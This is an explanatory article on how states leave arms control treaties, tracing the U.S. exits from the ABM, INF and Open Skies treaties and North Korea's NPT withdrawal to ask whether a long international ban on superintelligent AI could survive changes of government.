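# Arms control treaty withdrawals after changes of government, and what they imply for long bans on advanced AI

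## How does a state leave an arms control treaty, and who decides?

In arms control agreements, states promise one another to limit, reduce or give up particular weapons, or to let each other check on their forces. Most of the major ones date from the Cold War and the years just after it. Many have no end date, but several of these have ended because one of the parties left.

The United States made four of the five best-known exits from arms control agreements since 2000. In 2002 it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. In 2018 it left the Iran nuclear deal, which traded limits on Iran's nuclear programme for relief from sanctions. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and in 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which let its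 members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to acquire nuclear arms.

In all five cases, the leader who withdrew from the treaty was not the one who had joined it. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to adopt a decades-long ban on superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in most fields. Such a ban would have to outlast many changes of government. How relevant the five withdrawals are to its prospects depends on whether the new leaders caused them, which depends partly on what the law allowed those leaders to do.

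### Withdrawal, suspension and expiry

A treaty is a legally binding agreement between states. United States law uses the word more narrowly, for an agreement that two thirds of the Senate has approved. A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not binding under treaty law, though a government that breaks one may lose trust or provoke retaliation. Of the five agreements, only the Iran deal was a political commitment.

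Withdrawal, which treaty texts also call denunciation, is a state's formal exit from an agreement. *Terminating Treaties*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2012), treats the two words as synonyms. A treaty between two states ends when either one leaves, but when one member leaves a treaty among many, the others remain bound and may later leave too. Open Skies survived the American exit on November 22, 2020, but Russia had also left by December 18, 2021, according to the record that Canada keeps as one of the treaty's two depositaries (Government of Canada, *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*).

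Withdrawing under an exit clause also differs from breaking a treaty's rules while remaining a party. The withdrawing state acts openly and needs no other state's consent, as Helfer (2005) stresses in *Exiting Treaties*, and it faces different reputational consequences and a different risk of sanctions. It is still responsible for any violation it committed before the exit took effect.

A state can stop carrying out an agreement without leaving it, which is called suspension. An agreement can also expire if it reaches its end date and nobody extends it. Both happened to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its negotiators gave it ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

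Negotiators of the NPT also began with a fixed term. They provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long to extend the treaty, and on May 11, 1995, its members extended it indefinitely. The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties were of "unlimited duration" from the start. The phrase means only that a treaty has no end date, and all three also had a clause setting out how a party could withdraw. *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* (Christol 2002) examined this combination just after the United States had used such a clause.

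### The supreme-interests clause

The standard exit clause in nuclear arms control, which lawyers call the supreme-interests clause, lets a state leave a treaty if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The clause goes back to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show how the drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) adopted the clause and added conditions.

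Article XV of the ABM Treaty contains this clause (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, text from the Federation of American Scientists), and the INF Treaty repeats it almost word for word (Reagan Library, 1987). Both treaties required six months' notice to the other party, with a statement of the extraordinary events that prompted the withdrawal. Article X of the NPT requires only three months' notice, but the notice must go to the Security Council as well as to every other member (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs).

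The words "if it decides" let the departing state judge for itself whether the events were extraordinary and whether they threatened it. Other parties can dispute that judgement, but the supreme-interests clause gives them no vote. The constraint on leaving is therefore more political than legal, because a government has to put its reasons in writing and other governments can then criticize them.

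A state leaving the Open Skies Treaty does not have to give a reason, according to the article-by-article analysis hosted by FAS under the heading *Article XIII*. It must give at least six months' notice, and the depositaries must then convene a conference of the members 30 to 60 days after receiving the notice to consider how the withdrawal affects the treaty.

A departing state remains fully bound by the treaty during the notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and being free of the obligations. Helfer points out that this discourages governments from quitting one day in order to do what the treaty forbids the next. A state may also cancel its notice at any time before it takes effect. This is the only built-in chance to save a treaty threatened by a change of government, since a successor who takes office during the notice period can cancel the exit. With a six-month notice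 period, the successor gets that chance only if the outgoing president gives notice in the last half year of the term.

### When the treaty has no exit clause

Lawyers start with the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets default rules for leaving a treaty. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and scholars still disagree about how many of its exit rules bind states that haven't joined.

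Article 54 covers the ordinary case. A party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree.

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties that don't mention termination or withdrawal. It presumes that no party may leave unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the departing state must give twelve months' notice, twice what the ABM Treaty required. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing drafts for the International Law Commission, proposed one list of treaties that states could leave without an exit clause, including alliances and trade agreements, and another of treaties they could not, including disarmament treaties. Helfer recounts that the lists divided the Commission, which compromised on the vaguer test of intention and nature. In a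 sample of 142 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010, more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause, although most agreements in the sample were between two states.

In 1997 North Korea tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General said it could leave only with the consent of every other party. The committee that oversees the covenant concluded that no member could denounce it, reasoning that the rights belonged to the people of the country and that a change of government could not take them away. North Korea submitted its overdue report to the committee in 2000, so it seems to have accepted that it was still bound by the covenant, although it walked out of the NPT. The obvious legal difference is that the NPT has a withdrawal clause.

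Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A state cannot invoke a change that it brought about by its own breach. Courts read these conditions narrowly, and a new government is not enough to meet them. After the fall of communism, Hungary tried to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, arguing among other things that the political order behind the treaty had vanished. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the argument and held that the treaty still bound Hungary. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds it hard to predict which changes would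 meet the test for an agreement to limit AI, but offers one likely example, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. A government that wants to leave therefore has good reason to present its exit as a response to cheating, whether or not that is its real motive.

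### Who decides at home

Under international law, a withdrawal notice from a head of state, head of government or foreign minister counts however the government reached its decision, and other states need not check it against that country's constitution. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) explains that if a leader sends a notice in violation of domestic law and never corrects it, the state has left the treaty internationally, but the treaty or the statute that implements it may still bind the government at home.

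Of 190 written constitutions, only 43 have a provision on leaving treaties, and all but four of those require the legislature's approval for at least some exits. In most of the other countries, the executive has acted alone. Helfer expects executives in authoritarian states to do so whatever the constitution requires.

Under the United States Constitution, the president needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present to join a treaty, but there is no rule for leaving one. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. It held no comparable vote before the United States withdrew from either.

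The question of whether a president can leave a treaty without Congress's consent has reached the Supreme Court once, in *Goldwater v. Carter*. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he was ending the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that he needed the legislature's consent. On December 13, 1979, before the notice had run out, the Court dismissed the case without deciding that question. Four justices regarded the dispute as a political question that courts should leave to the president and Congress. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it premature because Congress as a body had taken no formal stand against Carter. The treaty ended. Helfer calls the result de facto approval of unilateral withdrawal, which is a fair description of practice, but the law remains unsettled for cases where Congress does take a formal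 stand. Congress did so for one treaty in December 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It is still unknown whether courts would enforce that bar.

Other courts have been less reluctant to intervene. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval to give notice of leaving the European Union. The next month a South African court struck down the government's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, and the government revoked it. Both rulings were useful because they came before any exit had taken effect.

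Even the argument in *Goldwater* does not apply to a political commitment. If a president can make the promise alone, a successor can presumably end it alone.

### The five cases

The leaders in the table are those of the state that left, and for the NPT the years are those of North Korea's membership.

| Agreement | Year agreed | Legal form | Notice required | Date of exit | Leader who made it | Leader who ended it | Years in force |
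|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Treaty, two parties | Six months, with a statement of extraordinary events | June 13, 2002 | Richard Nixon (Republican) | George W. Bush (Republican) | Nearly 30 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Treaty, two parties | Six months, with a statement of extraordinary events | August 2, 2019 | Ronald Reagan (Republican) | Donald Trump (Republican) | 31 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1992 | Treaty, many parties | Six months, no reasons needed | November 22, 2020 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | Donald Trump (Republican) | Nearly 19 |
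| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | Political commitment | None | May 8, 2018 | Barack Obama (Democrat) | Donald Trump (Republican) | Just over 2, from the start of sanctions relief |
| NPT | 1968 (North Korea joined in 1985) | Treaty, many parties | Three months, to all members and the Security Council, with a statement of extraordinary events | Announced January 10, 2003; validity disputed | Kim Il Sung | Kim Jong Il | 17 |

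North Korea claimed that its withdrawal took effect one day after the announcement, arguing that it had already served nearly all of a notice period in 1993. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

A change of government, meaning a new leader taking office, can take three forms. The new leader may come from the same party or ruling group, as Kim Jong Il did when he succeeded his father. The leader may bring a different party to power, as George W. Bush and Trump both did. Or the whole regime may change, as in Iran in 1979 or the Soviet Union in 1991. None of the five exits followed a change of regime. The Soviet collapse was the most drastic upheaval during the ABM and INF treaties, but it ended neither of them. Successor states took over the obligations, and when Bush gave notice on the ABM Treaty on December 13, 2001, he sent it to Russia and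 three other former Soviet republics, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

Of the four agreements in the table that the United States left, only the Iran deal was made under one party's president and ended by the other's. Republican presidents both signed and ended the other three.

Another problem with reading the table as evidence is that an American president can serve at most ten years, so any later withdrawal from a treaty must come under a president who did not sign it. The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties all lasted longer than that. Counting from signature, they survived twelve changes of president between them, nine of which also changed the party in the White House. The United States then left each treaty under the next new president. Those last three changes all brought in a new party, but this is a hint at most, because the numbers are small and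 several treaties passed through the same elections. The new leaders did not act at once either. Bush took eleven months to give notice on the ABM Treaty, and Trump took more than three years on Open Skies. Kim Jong Il had been in power for more than eight years when North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Separating cause from coincidence takes three tests, which apply to each case in turn:

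1. Did the new leader want out before taking office? Campaign speeches, votes and the writings of close advisers can answer this. If the wish appeared only later, something that happened in office may have produced it.
2. Was the agreement already failing under the predecessor? Accusations of cheating, stalled talks and suspended obligations would all count, and a successor who inherits them may only be finishing what others began.
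3. Would the rival candidate or faction probably have stayed?

The question about the rival matters most because it is the causal question itself, and the other two are mostly evidence for answering it. But nobody can observe the answer. For an American election, the rival's platform and record give a reasonable basis for a guess, but for North Korea, where no rival stood, the guess is much weaker. A mixed result is also possible and may well be common. An agreement can be in real trouble when power changes hands, but only one of the contenders would have treated that as a reason to leave. The trouble and the change of government were then both causes, and neither would have been enough alone.

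## Why did the United States leave the ABM Treaty after thirty years?

The ABM Treaty had survived five changes of president when George W. Bush took office in January 2001, but he gave notice of withdrawal later that year. As a candidate, he had promised to leave if Russia would not amend the treaty. But Republicans in Congress had already been working against it for years, and Russia had also refused changes requested by Bush's predecessor, Bill Clinton.

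### What the treaty limited, and why

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys an incoming missile or warhead. When Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty on May 26, 1972, they agreed that neither country would use such weapons to defend its whole territory. Each could keep two small sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota but dismantled the system within months of deploying it, according to *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

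The negotiators also wanted to stop either side from preparing a nationwide defence, so they banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide interceptors.

In the ABM Treaty, each government agreed to leave its own cities open to attack. Nuclear deterrence depended on being able to retaliate after a first strike. A country that struck first could destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground, then use interceptors against the few that survived. Even a defence far too weak to stop a full attack might stop those, which could make a first strike look less dangerous to the attacker and give the rival a strong reason to build more missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic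 Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), offensive and defensive weapons were limited together because many officials believed that neither side would cut its missiles while the other built widespread defences. Nixon and Brezhnev signed a freeze on missile launchers on the same day as the treaty.

This reasoning assumes two large arsenals. It applies much less to a country with a handful of missiles, which could not hope to win an arms race against even a small American defence. Most of the later argument about the treaty was about whether the United States could build a defence against small arsenals without alarming Moscow.

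### Reagan reinterprets the treaty but stays in it

In 1983 Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences that included lasers and other weapons in space. Every administration had assumed that the ABM Treaty banned the testing of space-based systems, but lawyers at the Pentagon and the State Department then found another reading. The treaty defined an ABM system by the technology of 1972, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. For systems based on "other physical principles", an agreed statement provided only that the parties would discuss limits. The lawyers concluded that the ban on testing did not cover lasers, and argued that the Soviet negotiators had refused an American proposal to ban exotic weapons.

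Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced this "broad interpretation" on television on October 6, 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* (1986). The next day Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, pointed out in a memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, that the administration had been telling Congress and the allies the opposite.

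Reagan decided within a week. *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), his secret White House directive of October 11, called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the narrower one. He accepted that this made the research slower, costlier and technically less certain, but judged that it could still reach its goals. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting*, his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged him in February 1987 to adopt the broader reading, arguing that the cost of restraint had become very high, but Reagan did not restructure the programme.

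Congress supported the treaty at this point. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, concluded that the Senate had understood "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it was approving a ban on developing such weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. The Foreign Relations Committee warned that the reinterpretation could affect how senators treated the INF agreement then under negotiation. Clinton formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

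Reagan also had a legal ground for leaving that Bush later lacked. The Soviet Union was building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, which broke the treaty's rule on where radars could be located. Reagan demanded that it comply but did not withdraw. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

### The treaty loses its other party

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, some opponents of the treaty saw a chance for it to lapse, since the other party no longer existed. The Clinton administration wanted to keep it and in 1993 began negotiating over which states would take the Soviet Union's place. Naming Russia alone would have been a problem because Soviet early-warning radars stood in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and the interceptor test range was in Kazakhstan. Russia would have had parts of its system outside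 its own borders, in breach of the treaty. In September 1997 the United States signed a memorandum that made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joint successors, with one permitted missile defense site between them.

The same package dealt with defences against shorter-range missiles. The treaty did not limit these defences, but it did not clearly define them either. Iraq's Scud attacks in the 1991 Gulf War had made them a priority. The negotiators agreed to exempt interceptors with speeds up to 3 kilometres a second, as long as nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Each country still had to judge for itself whether systems with faster interceptors complied.

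Clinton argued that the succession memorandum did not need the Senate's approval, but the Senate forced him to submit it by attaching a condition to an unrelated treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Cerniello (1998) explained in *Administration, Congress Continue Debate Over Membership, Future of ABM Treaty* that some conservative Republicans believed defeating the memorandum would void the ABM Treaty. If they were right, just over a third of the senators could have ended a treaty that the president wanted to keep, because approval takes two thirds. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also questioned in *President Clinton's Contradictory Policy on the ABM Treaty* why the United States should be bound to a treaty partner that no longer existed.

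Clinton replied in May 1998 that the treaty would remain in force whatever happened to the memorandum. He left office without submitting it. Bush later sent his withdrawal notice to all four successor states, which implied that the treaty was still in force.

### Congress orders a missile defence

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, and many of them wanted a missile defence covering the whole country. In December 1995 Clinton vetoed a defence bill that would have required one by 2003, partly because it would have put the United States on course to break the treaty. The next year 41 members of the House sued him for failing to carry out a separate missile-defence law, according to a federal court's *Memorandum Opinion*.

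Two events in the summer of 1998 strengthened their case. A commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, later Bush's defence secretary, warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. Weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 made it American policy to deploy a defence against limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible". The Senate passed it 97 to 3, and Clinton signed it in July.

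Many Democrats voted for the act only after the Senate had added a commitment to keep negotiating reductions in Russian nuclear forces. Russia had tied those reductions to the treaty's survival, so the vote was not a clear verdict against the treaty. The act did not mention withdrawal, but it committed the United States to build a system that the treaty forbade, because the system was meant to cover every state and its planned site in Alaska was neither the capital nor the North Dakota missile field.

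Clinton tried to avoid the conflict by amending the treaty, but Russia refused. Failed tests gave him a reason to put off the choice. The first attempt to hit a target in space had succeeded in October 1999, but the next two had failed. On September 1, 2000, he announced that he was not confident enough in the system to begin deployment and left the decision to the next president.

### Bush gives notice

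In a September 1999 speech at the Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, Bush said that he would offer Russia amendments to the treaty and promptly give notice of withdrawal if it refused them. Once in office, he sought to replace the treaty rather than amend it. Putin (2001) said in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* that Russia had turned down repeated American proposals for both countries to withdraw together.

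The administration already wanted to leave the treaty before the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, but the attacks made leaving easier at home. Democrats had taken control of the Senate that June, and early in September those on its Armed Services Committee voted to require Congress's approval before the administration could spend money on tests that would break the treaty. They dropped the provision after the attacks.

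Bush announced the withdrawal on December 13, 2001. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), he argued that the treaty "hinders our Government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile states with missiles, and called it one of the "last vestiges" of the Cold War. The treaty's supreme-interests clause required the United States to give reasons for leaving. The State Department's formal notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles since 1972, and said recent events had shown that some of those seeking such weapons would use them.

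That statement is a weak description of extraordinary events. Missiles had been spreading for decades, and the September 11 attackers had used airliners. The State Department did not accuse Russia of cheating and described relations with it as cooperative. But the treaty let each party decide for itself whether events justified withdrawal, so the United States could leave by citing a gradual trend.

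### What followed

The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. According to Atomic Archive, workers broke ground a few days later on the interceptor site in Alaska, which the treaty had banned. The United States had placed its first interceptors there by the end of 2004.

Putin at first reacted mildly, calling the decision a mistake but saying "with full certainty" that it did not threaten Russia, which had long had the means to penetrate missile defences. The White House seized on this the same day in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001).

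On June 14, 2002, the day after the American exit from the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. How much was lost is debatable, because START II had never entered into force. The Russian parliament had approved it in April 2000 on condition that the United States approve the 1997 package on missile defences, and nobody expected the Senate to do that. The American exit ended any remaining hope that START II would take effect. Russia kept its multiple-warhead land missiles and later built new ones.

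The Moscow Treaty, signed on May 24, 2002, replaced it and limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads. Bush had already announced cuts to that level in November 2001 (Congressional Research Service, 2005). In his December reply, Putin had asked for cuts that were "irreversible and verifiable". The treaty was binding, but it ran to only a few hundred words, contained no inspections of its own and did not require either country to destroy a warhead. The Senate approved it in March 2003. Its limit took effect on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

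Some members of Congress tried to stop the withdrawal. Senator Russ Feingold, a Democrat, failed to open a Senate debate in early June 2002, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. On June 6 Representative Dennis Kucinich offered a resolution calling on Bush to seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled it out of order, and the House voted 254 to 169 to set aside Kucinich's appeal. Kucinich and 31 other members sued on June 11, two days before the withdrawal took effect.

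Judge John Bates dismissed the suit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, on December 30, 2002. He held that the members lacked standing because they had suffered no personal injury that a court could remedy. Any loss of power was an injury to Congress as a whole, which had not authorized them to sue. He added that ending a treaty was a political question, as four justices had concluded in *Goldwater v. Carter*. Bates also listed steps Congress could have taken instead, such as refusing to fund missile defences, blocking nominations or rejecting other treaties. Neither house had formally objected in the year after Bush's announcement. The members decided in January 2003 not to appeal (Arms Control Association, 2003).

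Russian leaders later described the withdrawal as far more damaging than Putin had in 2001. On March 1, 2018, Putin presented new weapons, including a manoeuvring hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty.

Critics have good answers to this. Putin himself had said that Russia could already penetrate missile defences. The United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles in 2018, while Russia had well over a thousand deployed warheads. The glider grew out of a project that Soviet engineers began in the 1980s in response to SDI, while the treaty was in force.

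The Russian argument is stronger as a claim about the future. The treaty had capped the missile defences the United States could build until 2002. In November 2020 an American warship's interceptor destroyed a target that simulated an intercontinental missile, and in January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a defence against Russian and Chinese missiles that would include interceptors in space. The treaty had banned both sea-based and space-based systems. A Russian planner in 2002 could reasonably have worried about where the programme would go, even though the first interceptors posed little threat. The exit probably encouraged Russia's new weapons, but Putin's claim that it caused them goes too far.

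### Did the change of president cause the exit?

Bush said publicly sixteen months before his inauguration that he wanted the option of leaving the treaty. His campaign promise to withdraw depended on Russia refusing amendments, which it did throughout 2000.

It is harder to say whether the treaty was already failing under Clinton. In 2000 both countries observed its limits and neither accused the other of a serious breach, so in that sense it was in better shape than in 1985. But Clinton had put off resolving a conflict between the treaty and American law, which now called for a system that the treaty prohibited. The only amicable way to reconcile the two was an amendment that Russia would not accept.

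Al Gore, Clinton's vice president and Bush's opponent in 2000, would probably have stayed in the treaty, at least for his first term. The Democratic platform supported a limited defence compatible with the treaty, and the failed tests of 2000 would have given him a reason to wait at first. He might also have got an amendment, since Putin had less to fear from a limited deal than from losing the treaty altogether, and a president who seemed willing to stay could have offered one. But if Russia had kept refusing while the tests improved, as they did in 2001, Gore would have faced the same choice as Bush, under a law calling for deployment that the Senate had passed almost unanimously. The election explains why the United States left in 2001, and why it left outright instead of amending the treaty. It is less certain that a different result would have kept the treaty alive until, say, 2010.

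Bush's preferences and the loss of the Soviet adversary both contributed to the withdrawal, but neither explains it alone. Reagan had wanted missile defences at least as badly as Bush and stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier, and Clinton spent most of those years trying to preserve the treaty. The collapse did make leaving less risky. In 1985, leaving could have started an arms race with a rival that had a working missile defence around Moscow and far more money for missiles than Russia had in 2001. Bush could expect Russia to complain and do little, and at first he was right.

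The pressure to leave came from missile-defence technology and its supporters in Congress. Without the 1999 act and a system ready for construction, Bush would have had little practical reason to leave in his first year. The technology was not mature, but after the failures of 2000 the next two attempts to hit a target, in July and December 2001, both succeeded. Engineers also had a design and a site, and the treaty blocked both. Congress also let the withdrawal go ahead. Leading senators had fought a mere reinterpretation of the treaty in 1987, but neither house would vote against withdrawal in 2001 or 2002.

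The five earlier handovers fit this account. Each new president inherited the same withdrawal clause that Bush used.

| New president | Change of party? | What happened to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald Ford, 1974 | No | The United States gave up its one permitted site |
| Jimmy Carter, 1977 | Yes | The first five-year review found that the treaty needed no amendment |
| Ronald Reagan, 1981 | Yes | He claimed a right to a broader reading but did not use it |
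| George H. W. Bush, 1989 | No | He opened talks with Russia about allowing wider defences |
| Bill Clinton, 1993 | Yes | He restored the narrow reading and later sought amendments |
| George W. Bush, 2001 | Yes | He withdrew |

Ford and Carter had nothing to gain by leaving, because the United States had just abandoned the one missile defense system the treaty allowed it. Reagan wanted a missile defense that the treaty forbade, but it was still in the laboratory, and he could pursue the research without leaving. The elder Bush had a cooperative partner in Moscow and hoped to change the treaty by agreement. Clinton believed in the treaty and thought Russian arms reductions depended on it.

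The ABM Treaty's survival for its first twenty-eight years is weaker evidence of its strength than it seems. For most of that time it prohibited a defence that no American president was able to build, so presidents gave up little by keeping it. The first real test came when a limited missile defence seemed buildable and supporters of building one had the votes to demand it. Clinton put off the decision in 2000, and his successor, George W. Bush, withdrew from the treaty. No president since Bush has tried to bring it back.

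## Why did the United States leave the INF and Open Skies treaties, and why did the next president not return?

The United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty when it left in 2019, and of breaking the Open Skies Treaty when it left in 2020. It had made no such accusation when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Donald Trump decided to leave both the INF and Open Skies treaties, though American complaints about Russia's conduct under them had begun before he took office. Joe Biden criticized the Open Skies exit before his election but declined to reverse it as president.

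### What the INF Treaty banned and destroyed

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO responded in 1979 by agreeing that its European members would accept new American missiles of similar range and that the United States would try to negotiate limits on such missiles with Moscow.

The treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not ban missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Each country also had to destroy its existing missiles of this kind, along with their launchers and support equipment, within three years of the treaty's entry into force, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty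 (INF Treaty)* (1987).

The United States gave up its Pershing ballistic missiles and its ground-launched cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20 and five other types. The protocol on destruction, which the Reagan Library reprints, required crews to burn or blow up the stages of most of the ballistic missiles and cut the bodies of cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They had to saw through the launchers away from the joints so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. Inspectors from the other country watched. Each side could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance equipment first, so the treaty did not eliminate the warheads.

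### How Russia built a banned missile

The treaty's exemption for missiles at sea and in the air left a gap in its testing rules. A country could fly a missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy that missile only on ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had exploited this. It flew a new cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could have been legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a banned missile that it could fire from a vehicle. Coats said the work had probably begun by the mid-2000s and that Russia had completed the flight tests by 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

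American officials noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, told members of Congress about it in late 2011 and raised it with Russia in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department said in its annual compliance report that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. The report gave no evidence and no details of the missile, but the department repeated the finding every year through 2018.

Barack Obama's officials maintained that the INF Treaty still served the United States and its allies, and that they aimed to bring Russia back into compliance. They reviewed economic and military ways of pressing Moscow, which would not admit that the missile existed. In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes about compliance. The commission met in mid-November, about a week after Trump's election, and made no progress. Obama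 had by then objected to the missile's testing for three years. In December, the month before Trump took office, Russia apparently began deploying the missile, moving one brigade from the test site to another base.

### From a finding to an exit

Trump's policy in his first year was close to Obama's. On December 8, 2017, the INF treaty's thirtieth anniversary, his administration said it would press Russia by continuing talks, imposing economic penalties on those involved in making the missile, and beginning research on an American equivalent within the treaty's limits. It promised to drop the penalties and the research if Russia complied. Thomas Shannon, a senior State Department official, called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". After the administration published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but insisted that it had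 flown less than 480 kilometres.

On October 20, 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. Russia's position had hardly changed in those ten months, but Trump had changed advisers. In April 2018 he had made John Bolton his national security adviser. Bolton had publicly argued in 2011 that the United States should either bring other countries into the treaty or abandon it. Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, was also losing patience. He had said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", but by October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable".

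On December 4, 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach" of the INF Treaty, a legal ground for ending it, and gave Russia 60 days to comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. On February 2, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on August 2, 2019.

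Nikolai Sokov, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2021) that the American approach was an ultimatum. Under both Obama and Trump, he writes, Washington asked Russia to confess and never seriously explored a compromise. He has a point about the style of the talks, but the Geneva offer would have settled little, since an inspector cannot tell how far a missile flies by looking at it. Russia had also deployed several battalions of the missile by then, and it is hard to see what compromise could have left those in place.

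China was another reason for the United States to leave the INF Treaty. It had never joined and had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty denied to the United States. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the exit, advocates of leaving wanted the freedom to place such missiles in Asia. Cato argued that the new missiles would not change the strategic situation there and could make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear. The United States could also already launch missiles of the same range from ships and aircraft. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2021), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, counted China's missiles among the causes of the exit, and Mark Esper, a later defence secretary, spoke of deploying American ones in Asia. The formal American case concerned only Russia, so it is hard to judge how much China mattered.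 If it mattered a lot, even full Russian compliance might not have saved the treaty.

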